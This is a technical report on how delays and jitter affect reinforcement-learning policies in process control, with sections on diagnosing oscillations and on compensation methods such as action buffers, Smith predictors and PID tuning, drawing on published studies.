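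The buffer can also make a working loop unstable. If the gain is 5 and the latency is nearly always 2 s but occasionally 12 s, a fixed age of 12 s exceeds the delay margin of 11.4 s, so the loop would be unstable all the time to guard against a rare delay. Even at the lower gain, the dead time would rise from 22 to 32 s, which by McMillan's rule raises the smallest achievable peak error by about 45%. The fixed age should therefore be well below the loop's delay margin. If it isn't, it is better to repair the slow connection or lower the gain.

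Lincoln (2002), in *Jitter Compensation in Digital Control Systems*, uses timestamps to measure delays and corrects for them by adding a linear compensator to an existing controller, rather than holding messages back. Designing the compensator doesn't require a full model of the process.

### The conservative agent

Lee and colleagues propose a *conservative agent*, a policy that waits to use each reading until it is as old as the maximum delay. They prove that this makes a task with bounded random delays equivalent to one with a constant delay, so any learning method for constant delays applies. They combine it with one such method, BPQL, whose policy receives the delayed reading and all the actions taken since that reading.

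They tested it on six simulated tasks outside process control, five with robots that walk, run or hop and one with an inverted pendulum. Delays were random, with all lengths up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps equally likely. Twenty steps lasted between 0.16 and 1 s, depending on the task. Each method trained for a million steps with five random seeds. Scores in the table are averaged over the six tasks and scaled so that random actions score 0 and a policy trained without delay scores 1.

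| Longest delay | Conservative agent | Best other method |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10 steps | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 steps | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The results were also close to those of BPQL under a constant delay of the same maximum length, as the proof predicts. However, on one running robot, the conservative agent scored 7 to 22% higher than the constant-delay version at all three settings. The equivalence can't explain this gap, which probably reflects differences between training runs.

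The inverted pendulum is an exception to these averages, and it matters for process control because it is the task most like a single control loop. At the longest delay, a method that predicts the current state with a learned model scored 0.97 on this task, compared with 0.58 for the conservative agent. When the plant is simple enough to predict, waiting for the worst-case delay and learning from long lists of past actions may be harder than predicting the current state.

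The conservative agent also ignores every newer reading already in its buffer. With delays spread evenly up to a maximum, this roughly doubles the average delay. The increase is far greater when most delays are short and a few are very long. On the library WiFi, it would raise a typical delay from one step to 49. Lee and colleagues suggest setting a cutoff at a high percentile of the delays and using the previous reading in place of any that arrive later. For the library recording, a cutoff at the 99th percentile would be 16 steps.

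### Sending a table of possible actions

A policy can't know when it chooses an action how long the message will take to reach the plant. Wikman and colleagues deal with this by sending a table of actions instead of a single one. For the heated stream, a small table might contain these valve positions:

| If the message arrives after | On arrival | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
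| 1 step | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 steps | 42% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 steps | 41% | 41% | 41% |

A small program next to the plant measures how old the message is when it arrives and selects the matching row. It applies the first position in that row at once, then moves along the row until a newer message arrives. If it reaches the end, it repeats the last position. It discards messages that are later than the last row allows, or that arrive after a newer one. Fast messages therefore take effect immediately, and the valve still has instructions during a short run of losses.

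To fill each row, the policy uses a learned model to predict the plant's state at that arrival time. The prediction depends on which earlier actions will take effect in the meantime, which is also unknown. The policy treats earlier messages as if they took as long as the one it is planning for. This works best when slow messages come in clusters, as they did on the WiFi networks.

The tests covered five simulated walking, running and hopping robots under five kinds of delay: the two WiFi recordings, a simulated queue, and two artificial networks that alternated between good and bad periods. The researchers added 5% random noise to the actions, because in a fully predictable simulation a perfect model could cancel any delay. The methods used for comparison included BPQL, with messages held back so that they all arrived with the same worst-case delay.

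The table method scored highest in 24 of the 25 combinations. On the running robot with the library delays, it scored 8,369, compared with 3,209 for BPQL, which used readings 16 steps old on a network where the typical delay was one step. When the researchers let the competitors assume shorter delays and occasionally be wrong, the table method was best in only 15 of the 25. Much of its advantage therefore came from avoiding excessive padding, which a lower cutoff sometimes achieves more simply. Each score is the best reached during training, so it overstates the performance of a policy picked at a fixed time.

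On a process plant, the method would require new logic in the DCS, and it would help only if latency often spans several control intervals. The heated stream's policy makes a decision every 5 s and latency is 1 to 4 s, so every message arrives within one interval. The table would then have a single row, and the DCS could remove the jitter by applying each action at the start of the next interval.

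## Reported oscillations and how to find their cause

If a loop starts to oscillate when a policy takes over, the cause may be late actions, a sticking valve, a reward that led the policy to make large moves, or a disturbance from upstream. Published experiments include examples of several of these causes, and the period and shape of an oscillation help to tell them apart.

### A valve policy trained without delay

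Wafi, Siami and Sznaier (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning in Closed-Loop Systems with Time Delays*, simulated a valve and a process with a gain of 3.8163 and a lag of 156.46 s. They trained a DDPG policy with no delay, then ran it unchanged with constant delays between 5 and 300 s. The policy's inputs were the measurement, the error and the integral of the error, with no action buffer, so it couldn't allow for corrections that had not yet taken effect.

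The policy followed the setpoint at delays below about 20 s and did worse at longer ones. A PID controller and LQR (LQI without the integral term) also deteriorated as the delay grew, and both diverged at 300 s. With a delay of 10 s, the same policy performed worse on a version of the process modified to be unstable without control than on the original.

The limit of 20 s is approximate, because the tested delays were 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 300 s, with none between 10 and 25 s, and the paper's conclusion gives a range of 10 to 20 s. Wafi's expanded version reuses the same simulations, so it is not independent confirmation. It warns that the results depend on the particular controller gains and settings and are not universal delay margins. Neither version reports the gains or the period of any oscillation. Every run also included a sticking valve, so none shows the effect of delay alone.

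Still, one would expect a limit near 20 s from an aggressive policy. A proportional controller that became unstable at 20 s on this process would have a gain of about 3.4. The PID controller in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, the source of the process model, has a proportional gain of only 0.36 and would tolerate about 108 s of total dead time by the delay margin calculation. The reward in the 2024 study encouraged aggressive action because it rose steeply as the error approached zero and did not penalize valve movement.

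20 s is 13% of this process's lag, while the heated stream's pipe has a dead time equal to 20% of its lag. An equally aggressive policy would therefore have trouble controlling the heated stream even without any computer latency.

### Tank levels that oscillated without delay

A learned controller can also oscillate when its timing is perfect. In a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Reinforcement learning in process control*, Mageli (2019) trained policies to control the level in simulated tanks using the outlet valves. The policies kept every level within the allowed band of 4 to 6 m but made large valve moves, and the levels oscillated. With two tanks in series, each cycle took about 25 steps.

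Timing doesn't explain this 25-step cycle. The tank model had no delay, and the simulator's only "action delay" was there to make the graphics easier to follow. The policies trained and ran in the same simulator. The wait between decisions does add some delay, but one step of delay would typically cause a cycle of only a few steps.

Mageli mainly blames the reward, which gave one point for every step with the level between 4 and 6 m. A policy scored the same whether it held the level at 5 m or let it swing across that band, and the reward did not penalize large valve moves. On the second tank, the deep Q-learning policy used only two of its ten valve positions. Policies trained with two other algorithms opened the valve sharply when the level passed 5 m, probably because one of their inputs indicated only whether the tank was more than half full.

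Ordinary proportional controllers had the same problem when Mageli tuned them only for the smallest squared error. They became smooth after he chose gentler settings, such as a closed-loop time constant of 200 s instead of 31 s for the first tank. This supports his explanation, since neither the reward nor the automatic tuning penalized valve movement.

### Fibre drawing with the delay present in training

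In *Dynamic Control of a Fiber Manufacturing Process using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and Anthony (2019) trained a policy directly on a small laboratory machine that melts glue sticks and draws them into fibre. Every 250 ms, the policy set the feed rate and the speed of the spool that winds the fibre. A change in feed rate took about 10 s, or 40 steps, to affect the measured diameter, and this delay was present throughout the three and a half hours of training.

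The policy was a recurrent network that received the last 50 observations and actions, covering 12.5 s. When the target diameter changed in random steps, its root mean square error was 30 µm, compared with 34 µm for a model predictive controller and 62 µm for a PI controller. The advantage over PI came partly from knowing the target up to 12.5 s in advance, information the PI controller lacked. With a constant target, the three controllers did not differ significantly.

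The researchers also trained versions with a shorter history. With 25 steps, which cover less than the delay, the policy performed worse. With a single step, its commands fluctuated violently. The machine and its delay were the same in each case, so the delay alone can't have caused the fluctuation. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the missing history, which the policy needed both to follow the delayed response and to allow for the machine's random variation. The experiment did not separate the two or change the delay after training.

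### Why plant reports are scarce

A short search of research preprints found no case of a learned controller in a laboratory, building, water system or chemical plant beginning to oscillate after its delay or scan rate changed. The search did not cover the trade press or company reports, which may describe such cases.

The closest case is a laboratory vacuum system built to support the design of a particle accelerator. In *Autonomous Pressure Control in MuVacAS via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Llorente, Morant Navascués and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a neural-network model of the system, fitted to about nine hours of data. In the data, argon entered near the chamber whose pressure the policy had to control, but the injector on the real system was farther away.

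The policy still reached its targets, but it needed more control actions and fell short when the targets changed every 50 s. PID controllers tuned for the old injector position did not perform satisfactorily. The study reports no oscillation. Moving the injector probably changed the dead time, lag and gain together, so the result can't show how much delay the policy tolerates.

Other deployments had problems with different causes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) ran a policy every 15 minutes in a real test building. They traced its problems to random variation in training, inaccurate training data and equipment that didn't reach its setpoints, and reported no oscillation. In the heating network of Lademann and colleagues, the heat store switched frequently between charging and discharging, but it did so in simulation too, so a change in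 timing probably didn't cause this.

Outside process control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025) describes a laboratory rig where a motor counteracts vibrations caused by a flow. The researchers first assumed that the motor responded instantly, and the policy reduced the vibration only to about 80% of its uncontrolled size. They then examined the effect of delays in the loop. The motor's lag was already present when the policy trained on the rig, so the delay didn't change here either.

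Plant reports are lacking partly because few policies are run outside simulation. Lademann and colleagues say that most studies on industrial energy systems do not go beyond simulation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a 2024 survey, finds that a set of connected tanks is the most common test environment in process control.

Oscillations on real plants may also go unstudied. Safety logic can return control to the old system before a pattern becomes clear, and operators have more reason to switch off a policy that performs badly than to experiment with it. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that changes in delay are harmless.

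### What the period reveals

Of the half cycle of lateness that sustains an oscillation, a long process lag accounts for nearly a quarter of a cycle, so the delay has to account for the other quarter. If the process has no lag and the controller has no integral term, the delay has to account for the whole half cycle. At the stability limit, the period is therefore

long lag: period ≈ 4 × total delay

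dead time only: period ≈ 2 × total delay

The total delay includes the delay in the pipe, the latency and the average wait between decisions. Suppose the PI-like policy on the heated stream has a gain of 5, and the temperature swings steadily every 126 s. The total delay is about a quarter of this period, or 31 s. The pipe accounts for 20 s, so the computers and network must add about 11 s. This is 2 s more than the delay budget predicted, and the engineer can find this discrepancy without any timestamps.

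Integral action makes the period longer. With dead time only, an integral-only controller also oscillates with a period of four times the delay rather than twice. On the heated stream, the PI-like rule for 10 s steps has a period of about 210 s, roughly ten times the delay, when it runs every second. A period far longer than four times the delay is a reason to check the integral term, or any input that accumulates errors, before looking for a slow connection.

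When the control interval is too long, the error on the integrating tank, which has no dead time, changes sign at every decision, so the oscillation period is two intervals. If the dead time spans several intervals, the error doesn't alternate this way, and four times the total delay is a better estimate of the period.

Slow data logging can make a fast oscillation look slower than it is. If the plant's database stores one value every 30 s, a 40 s cycle appears as a 120 s cycle. The engineer should therefore record the measurement and the valve command at every DCS scan before estimating the period.

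### How a growing oscillation becomes steady

An unstable oscillation grows forever in a linear calculation, but on a plant it settles at a constant size after the valve reaches its limits, fully open and fully closed.

If the heated stream's policy has a gain of 5 and the total delay is 40 s, each cycle takes about 150 s and is about 1.9 times as large as the one before. A valve that normally sits at 50% and starts by swinging one percentage point either way reaches its limits after about 15 minutes.

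From then on, the policy outputs larger and larger corrections, but the valve can't deliver them. As the temperature swing grows, the valve moves less in proportion to it, as if the policy's gain were falling. The swing stops growing when this effective gain has dropped to 3.9, the loop's stability limit with a delay of 40 s. The temperature then swings by about 15% of the thermometer's range in each direction, every 160 s, until someone intervenes.

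A loop can therefore oscillate steadily even when it is far from stable. A policy with ten times the gain would produce a somewhat larger swing with the same period. A small cut in gain would be enough for a loop just past its limit but would do almost nothing for one far past it. The start of the recording is more informative because the growth from one cycle to the next shows how far past the limit the loop is.

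Wafi and colleagues' valve equation includes friction but no end stops, which is consistent with responses that diverged at 300 s. With real valve limits, the same controllers would have ended in large, steady cycles.

### Sticking valves and jumping policies

Friction can keep a loop oscillating even if its delay is well within the margin. In the model used by both valve studies, the valve stays still until the command differs from its position by more than a set threshold, which is 8.4 points in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*. It then jumps to within about 3.5 points of the command, so each move is at least 4.9 points. The integral term slowly moves the command until the valve jumps too far, then moves it back. On a plot, the command slopes steadily while the valve position stays flat and then steps.

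Valves are a common cause of oscillation. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* cites one estimate that they cause 30% of oscillations in process loops, and another that they are the main cause in 32% of inefficient controllers. Inspecting the valve is also much quicker than retraining the policy.

If the policy itself jumps between a few positions, as in Mageli's tanks, the command is a square wave from the first cycle rather than an oscillation that grows gradually. The period alone can be misleading, because on a process with a long lag, a jumping policy with delayed readings also tends to cycle with a period of about four times the delay.

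An engineer can check for jumps without touching the plant. They can copy the policy to another computer, vary the temperature input in small steps while keeping the other inputs at realistic values, and plot the valve position the policy returns. A sudden jump in the plot shows the fault. A recurrent network also needs a realistic input history for each point.

### Trials that change one thing at a time

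The pattern of an oscillation suggests a cause, which a trial can confirm. The trials in the table are safest to run in a simulator that reproduces the oscillation. Operators have to agree to any trial on the plant and should keep the existing safety limits active during it.

| Suspected cause | Trial | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream disturbance | Hold the valve still | Oscillation continues |
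| Sticking valve | Move the valve by hand in small steps | Position doesn't follow, then jumps |
| Too much delay | Remove a known delay | Period shortens by four times that delay, or the oscillation dies away |
| Control interval too long | Shorten the interval slightly | Period remains two intervals, or the oscillation dies away |
| Wrongly scaled integral term | Restore the training interval | Slow oscillation dies away |
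| Jumping policy | Vary its inputs offline | Command jumps at a small change |

The period in the delay row assumes a process with a long lag. On the heated stream, synchronizing the gateway with the policy removes 2.5 s of delay, so the period should fall by about 10 s. If the period doesn't change, delay probably doesn't set it.

Holding the valve still is a good first trial because it distinguishes causes inside the loop from causes outside it. But the trial suits only processes that settle by themselves, like the heated stream. The level in an integrating tank would drift, so a gently tuned PID controller should take over there instead. If the oscillation stops, the engineer still has to find out whether the policy, the delay or the valve caused it.

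*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* describes such a trial. Its policy, trained with the normal delay of 2.5 s and normal friction, settled faster than the PID controller, but tiny ripples persisted in the flow. The policy was then run in four simulations, with the delay and the friction each set to either its normal value or a hundredth of it. The ripples disappeared when both were low. From the other combinations, the paper concludes that the delay was the main cause.

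Four runs are few, but they can show whether the delay does harm only in combination with friction, which changing the delay alone would not show. Wafi and colleagues could separate the two causes by repeating their runs with the friction set to zero.

The ripples don't necessarily mean the loop was near instability. The study estimated a comfortable phase margin of 68° from a linear model fitted to the simulated responses. Such a model can miss a sharp controller reaction close to the setpoint. The controller may have learned to react this way because the reward rose steeply as the error shrank.

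The trained policy should stay the same throughout these trials. Retraining it with a corrected delay is a reasonable way to fix the oscillation but a poor test of its cause, because retraining produces a different policy even if nothing else changes. Prakash and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Given the same readings from the building, the policies' setpoints for the supply air temperature differed by 4.3 °C on average. If an oscillation disappears after retraining, the new delay setting may have cured it, or the new policy may happen to respond less strongly. The engineer can distinguish these explanations by training several policies with each delay setting and comparing the two groups.

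## Compensating for a known delay

An engineer can't remove every delay from a loop. Synchronizing the gateway with the policy saves 2.5 s on the heated stream, but the water still takes 20 s to travel down the pipe. If the remaining delay is known and constant, the controller can compensate for it.

### Actions that are still on their way

Reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the *Markov assumption*, that the current state and the chosen action determine what happens next, apart from chance. Suppose the policy on the heated stream decides every 10 s, and the computers add 10 s of latency to the 20 s in the pipe. The total delay is three steps, and the plant's rule becomes

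y(k+1) = 0.905 · y(k) + 0.095 · u(k−3)

If the policy's state is only the latest reading, y(k), the Markov assumption fails because the next reading also depends on an action from three steps ago. Two later actions have not yet affected the output.

Suppose the temperature is 2 points below the setpoint. If the valve has stayed at its resting position for the last three steps, the temperature will be 1.5 points too low three steps from now, and the policy should open the valve. If the valve has been 10 points further open during those steps, the temperature will be 1.1 points too high, and the policy should close it. A policy that receives only the current temperature has to choose the same action in both cases.

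Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, treat the earlier actions as a hidden part of the state. They cite an older result that a policy which makes no estimate of hidden states can be arbitrarily far from the best one. The remedy is to put the actions into the policy's input:

x(k) = [ y(k), u(k−3), u(k−2), u(k−1) ]

Once the policy has chosen u(k), the next state is

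x(k+1) = [ 0.905 · y(k) + 0.095 · u(k−3), u(k−2), u(k−1), u(k) ]

Everything on the right is either in x(k) or is the new action, so the Markov assumption holds again. The three actions form the action buffer, which works like a queue. At each step the oldest action takes effect on the reading, the others move up and the new one joins at the end. The larger state also contains all that is necessary to predict the last reading that the new action can't change:

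y(k+3) = 0.741 · y(k) + 0.078 · u(k−3) + 0.086 · u(k−2) + 0.095 · u(k−1)

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed in 2003 that a larger state of this kind turns a delayed problem into an ordinary one. They also proved that observation delay and action delay are equivalent for the policy. Only the total matters, so a reading that arrives 7 s late and an action that arrives 3 s late need the same buffer as the reverse. Chen and colleagues proved the equivalence for an action delay of any whole number of steps.

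Real delays are rarely a whole number of steps. With a 5 s interval and a total delay of 23 s, the next reading depends on both u(k−4) and u(k−5), so the buffer needs to hold the last five actions. It should contain the positions that the DCS actually wrote to the valve, which differ from the policy's outputs when a limit applies or an operator intervenes. When the policy takes over from another controller, the buffer should start with that controller's last few positions instead of zeros.

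### The cost of a longer buffer

The number of inputs equals the number of measurements plus the product of the number of actions per step and the delay in steps. The heated stream needs four inputs with a three-step delay. A plant with 10 measurements, 6 valves and a 20-step delay would need 130.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* describes this growth as linear and manageable for short delays, while Chen and colleagues describe an exponential growth of the state space. Both are right, because the first refers to the number of actions in the buffer and the second to the number of possible histories. With ten possible valve positions, a three-step buffer can hold 1,000 different histories and a 20-step buffer 10²⁰. A neural network doesn't have to try them all, since similar histories have similar effects. But ordinary training still uses data to learn how actions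 move through the buffer, which the engineer already knew.

A buffer shorter than the true delay brings back the original problem. If the buffer holds three actions and the delay is five steps, the next reading depends on u(k−5), which has already dropped out of the input. A policy trained with a three-step delay also expects the effect of each action two steps too early, and corrects again when the effect doesn't appear. Kim and colleagues' fibre-drawing policy performed worse when its history was shorter than the delay.

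A buffer with spare places keeps the policy from missing information, but the policy may still weight the actions wrongly if the delay differs from the one in training. Chen and colleagues point out that changing the buffer's length changes the number of inputs, so the policy has to be retrained from scratch. A single policy for several delays, or for an unknown one, needs training that covers the possible delays.

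### Recurrent networks and forward models

A recurrent network can use its internal memory in place of the buffer, receiving the latest reading and the previous action at each step. According to the 2026 survey, the designer then doesn't have to choose a history length, and the network can learn which parts of the history matter. Training is harder, though, because the algorithm has to store and process whole sequences, the learning signal weakens over long delays, and results can depend on where the sequences are cut and how the memory is initialized.

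A forward model starts from the latest reading, applies the three waiting actions in the buffer in order, and passes the predicted reading to the policy or to a planning algorithm. For the heated stream, the formula for y(k+3) gives this prediction. When the delay changes, the engineer only changes the number of prediction steps. Errors in the model cause errors in the prediction. If the model overstates the valve's effect by 20%, three openings of 10 points produce a predicted rise of 3.1 points instead of 2.6. The prediction also leaves out any disturbance that the thermometer hasn't registered yet.

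Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks outside process control. Their method, DATS, learns how the undelayed system responds to an action and builds in the known queue of delayed actions. With a one-step delay, it performed as well as the same planner without delay on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two walking robots. A version that also had to learn the queue did as well on the pendulum and the cart-pole but worse on the robots, and a version that ignored the delay did worst.

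They then compared DATS with RTAC, a model-free algorithm that learns a policy from the larger state. The table gives average rewards on the pendulum, where higher is better. They trained the DATS model only with a one-step delay, but trained RTAC afresh for each delay.

| Delay | RTAC with action buffer | DATS, one model for all delays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 step | 121 | 154 |
| 2 steps | 109 | 164 |
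| 4 steps | 80 | 160 |
| 8 steps | −110 | 163 |
| 16 steps | −123 | 153 |

RTAC is a weak representative of action buffers because Ramstedt and Pal designed it for a one-step delay. The conservative agent of Lee and colleagues, which also uses a buffer, lost about half its score when the longest delay rose from 5 to 20 steps. The result in the last column is stronger, since a sixteenfold change in delay made almost no difference to a model that needed only 2,000 recorded steps. That result depended on the planner receiving the correct delay each time.

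The survey rates buffers as the easiest to implement but the worst at scaling to long delays. It rates recurrent networks best at scaling and predictors best at learning from little data, if the model is accurate. It rates none of the three as guaranteeing safety. These ratings are judgements drawn from the literature, not measurements under equal conditions. Still, the survey's advice to use predictors for long, regular delays suits process plants, because many of them have such delays and their engineers often already have a fitted model.

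### The Smith predictor

Process control has had a predictor of its own since 1957. The *Smith predictor* runs two copies of a plant model alongside the real plant and gives both the same valve positions. One copy includes the dead time and produces the output y_n. The other leaves it out and produces y_0. Instead of the measurement y, the policy receives

y_f = y − y_n + y_0

On the heated stream, y_0 is the calculated temperature in the tank, before the water enters the pipe. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, y and y_n cancel and the policy receives only y_0. If a disturbance changes the real temperature, y differs from y_n, and the predictor adds this difference to y_0 so that the policy can correct for the disturbance.

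The effect on stability follows from a few lines of algebra. Let G stand for the tank, T for the pipe's delay, K for a linear controller and R for the setpoint. The valve position is U and the reading is Y = G·T·U. Without a predictor, U = K(R − G·T·U), which gives

Y / R = K·G·T / (1 + K·G·T)

With an exact predictor the controller receives G·U, so U = K(R − G·U) and

Y / R = T · K·G / (1 + K·G)

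The delay T no longer appears in the denominator, which determines whether the loop oscillates. A factor containing T still multiplies the whole response, so the reading changes as late as before.

The predictor makes the PI-like policy with a gain of 10 usable on the heated stream, where it was unstable without one. When the setpoint rises by 1 point, the valve opens by 10 points at once and then falls back towards 1 point. The reading stays still for 20 s, reaches 63% of the change after 30 s and 95% after 50 s. The response to disturbances is slower. If the water in the tank suddenly turns colder, the thermometer registers it 20 s later, and the correction takes at least another 20 s to show.

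Wafi uses the predictor to separate training from delay compensation. The policy trains in a simulator without delay, and the engineer adds the predictor at deployment. No action buffer is needed because the predictor's model already receives every action.

### How wrong the modelled delay may be

If the model's delay is wrong, y and y_n no longer cancel after a valve movement, and the policy receives a false disturbance. Wafi proves that the loop stays stable if

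|true delay − modelled delay| · (peak of |s·Φ₀|) < 1

where Φ₀ = K·G / (1 + K·G) is the response of the closed loop without delay, and the peak is the largest value over all frequencies. If Φ₀ is a simple lag, 1/(λs + 1), then |s·Φ₀| equals ω/√(1 + λ²ω²), which rises towards 1/λ as the frequency ω increases. The permitted error is therefore λ, the time constant of the closed loop. For the PI-like policy on the heated stream, λ is 100 s divided by the gain.

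| Gain | Guaranteed delay error with the predictor | Delay margin without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 40 s | 42.8 s |
| 5 | 20 s | 11.4 s |
| 10 | 10 s | unstable |

A gain of 10 leaves little room for changes in the plant. If the water flow drops by a third, the pipe's delay rises from 20 to 30 s and uses up the whole allowance, before counting the longer lag in the tank. The DCS could update the model from a flow measurement. Wafi also describes how to estimate the delay from recorded data by finding the value that makes the model's output best match the plant's. The valve has to move enough during the recording for different delays to be distinguishable. Wafi's proof covers a fixed recording and does not guarantee stability if the estimate changes while the loop is running.

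An example in Grimholt and Skogestad's *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?* shows that the bound is cautious. The plant has equal dead time and lag. If each is 60 s, λ is 18 s and the bound permits an error of 18 s, but the loop stays stable until the real delay is 27 s shorter or 29 s longer than the modelled one. An ordinary PID loop fails only when the delay is too long, whereas a loop with a tightly tuned predictor could also oscillate if an engineer speeds up the connection without updating the model.

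The bound applies only to linear controllers and stable plants, so for a neural network it covers at most the linearization. The restriction to stable plants is more fundamental. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) shows algebraically that the predictor cancels the plant's unstable behaviour instead of controlling it, so even the smallest difference between plant and model grows without limit. A forward model avoids this by restarting from each new reading. Modified predictors also exist, and Normey-Rico, Santos and colleagues review designs for both stable and unstable plants in *Control of dead-time process*.

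A tank whose level has no natural resting point is a plant with one integrator, and it is a borderline case for the predictor. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* concludes that the predictor can stabilize a plant of this kind, while Grimholt and Skogestad exclude them because the predictor doesn't work for them. Both can be true because the predictor removes the controller's integral action on such a plant, so the level can be stable but stay off its setpoint after a lasting disturbance.

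These limits matter for the valve simulations, in which the policy trained without delay had trouble with delays beyond about 20 s. Wafi reports that the predictor made the effect of delay much smaller, with similar setpoint tracking across the tested delays. But the published plots with the predictor show only the version of the process that is unstable without control, which the theorem excludes. An exact simulation of this version can look good if it starts at rest, because the plant and model never diverge. On a real plant with the same time constant, any difference between the two would double about every 108 s. Wafi therefore treats the plots as evidence for the tested cases, not as proof of stability. Runs on the stable process with a deliberate error in the modelled delay would be more informative about a typical plant.

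### The case for a well-tuned PID controller

Grimholt and Skogestad doubt that the Smith predictor is worth using. They calculated the optimal PI controller, PID controller and Smith predictor with a PI controller inside it for four simulated processes, each with a dead time and at most one lag. They measured performance by the accumulated error after disturbances and required all the controllers to be equally robust. Their measure of robustness was how much the loop amplifies oscillations at the frequency where it amplifies them most. The table gives the reduction in error relative to PI at one level of robustness.

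| Lag divided by dead time | Smith predictor | PID |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (dead time only) | 11% | none |
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 8 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | −8% | 35% |

The heated stream has a ratio of 5, so a PID controller should do better there than a predictor. The same is true with the 60 s analyser, which lowers the ratio to about 0.9. The predictor does better only on the process with no lag, and even there its 11% advantage is doubtful. The predictor's delay margin drops suddenly as the tuning gets tighter, and on this process it drops before the tuning reaches the robustness level in the table.

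At an equal gain, a predictor makes the loop more tolerant of delay. In the heated stream, for example, the controller with a gain of 5 tolerates more delay with the predictor than without it. But engineers install a predictor to raise the gain, and the higher gain uses up that tolerance.

Defenders of the predictor point to processes with long dead times. Shinskey, in Control Global's *Killing Model-Based Control Dead Time*, calls model-based control ideal for paper machines and similar processes, but warns that it recovers slowly from disturbances when the lag dominates. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* illustrates the limits of PI control using a process with a dead time of 93.9 s and a lag of 40.2 s. A PI controller has to act slowly in such a loop, while a predictor allows quicker setpoint changes.

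Morgan and McMillan tested both situations in simulation for Control Global's *Face-off* (2025). Their main process had an effective dead time of 30 s and a lag of 200 s. The table gives the accumulated error per unit of disturbance or setpoint change, in seconds.

| Controller | Disturbance | Setpoint change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smith predictor, practical gain | 55 | 58 |
| PI | 22 | 75 |
| PI with dead-time compensation | 17 | 70 |
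| PID with dead-time compensation | 6.7 | 49 |

The predictor did better than plain PI on setpoint changes but clearly worse at rejecting disturbances, which is the more common task in a plant. The comparison did not hold the controllers to equal robustness, so it is weaker evidence about tuning in general than Grimholt and Skogestad's. On a second process with 100 s of dead time, the predictor came close to its theoretical best. But when its modelled delay was wrong by half, it soon diverged until the valve limits stopped it.

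The dead-time compensation in the last two rows is simpler. The PID controller computes its integral term by feeding its output back through a filter, and the engineer inserts a delay into that feedback. This requires an estimate of the dead time but no separate plant model. Operators also still see the real measurement, whereas a Smith predictor gives the PID block a calculated value that they could mistake for the plant's temperature.

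Compensation helps only after the controller is retuned. In a demonstration that McMillan gave for Emerson's *Dead Time Compensation* (2026), switching compensation on lengthened the rise time from 23.5 s to over 40 s. Raising the gain by 250% then cut it to about 10 s. When dead time dominated, overestimating it by less than 10% caused a jagged oscillation. The article's closing advice is to round the estimate up, which contradicts both this result and its finding that underestimates do little harm. *Face-off* reports more oscillation for errors in either direction, so measuring the delay is better than rounding the estimate.

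The choice is slightly different for a learned policy, because nobody can retune a neural network by changing two or three numbers. A predictor lets a policy trained without delay run on plants with different delays, which may matter more than a few percent of performance. But if the policy only holds one temperature, these comparisons are a reason to use a PID controller instead.

### Letting the policy adjust a PID loop

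A learned policy can also work with a PID controller. The PID loop stays in the DCS, and the policy changes either the loop's gains or, if it is a supervisory policy, the loop's setpoint.

Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tried the first arrangement on a laboratory rig at Honeywell, where a pump fills a tank that drains into another. One PID controller set the water flow according to the level, and another set the pump speed. The learning algorithm treated the level controller as the policy, whose only trainable parameters were its three gains and an anti-windup setting. A separate neural network estimated how good each action was, and the algorithm used those estimates to adjust the gains. If tracking became too poor, the software could return to gains known to be stable.

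The researchers used no simulator. Each trial was a setpoint change lasting about four minutes, and performance levelled off after about ten trials, or 40 minutes. The table compares the average of three learning experiments with two conventional tuning methods, Skogestad's SIMC rule and Honeywell's automatic tuner.

| Tuning method | Accumulated error | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
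| Reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s |
| Automatic tuner | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s |

The learned gains also kept a lower average error than the other two when the researchers half closed the tank's outlet or halved the gain of the flow controller. They did not vary the delay, and the rig was an easy case for timing, with a fitted dead time of 9 s against a lag of 301 s. The PID calculations ran in Matlab on a desktop computer, which exchanged data with the rig's controller over a network connection. The gains were trained on the rig, so they already suited that connection's latency. Moving them into the controller would remove some delay, and an ordinary PID loop tolerates that reduction.

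*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to choose new PID gains at every step. The simulated reactor has two PID loops, one for product concentration and one for volume, and each step lasts 12.5 s. The network receives the last three readings and setpoints. The PID formula then calculates a change in each action, so a sudden change of gains doesn't make the action jump.

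On setpoints partly outside the training range, this combined design scored −1.33 (zero is perfect), compared with −1.77 for a PID controller with fixed gains and −2.08 for a larger network that set the actions directly. The combined design also scored better than the direct network under an unmeasured change in the feed, at −1.38 against −1.76. It failed near the reactor's highest possible concentration, where more heating starts to destroy the product and a large positive gain makes the loop unstable. Including this region in training raised the score from −4.04 to −2.07. The simulation had no dead time, so these results don't test how the PID structure affects performance under delay.

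### Which timing faults a local loop removes

The answer depends on where the delay is. The table assumes that the PID calculation really does run in the DCS.

| Timing fault | With a local PID loop |
|---|---|
| Late, irregular or lost messages from the policy | The PID controller continues with its last gains or setpoint |
| New scan interval in the DCS module | The PID formula adjusts its integral and derivative terms |
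| Dead time in the pipe, valve or analyser | Remains in the loop |
| Gains learned with too little delay | The loop can still oscillate |
| Old readings in the policy's input | The policy adjusts the gains or setpoint too late |

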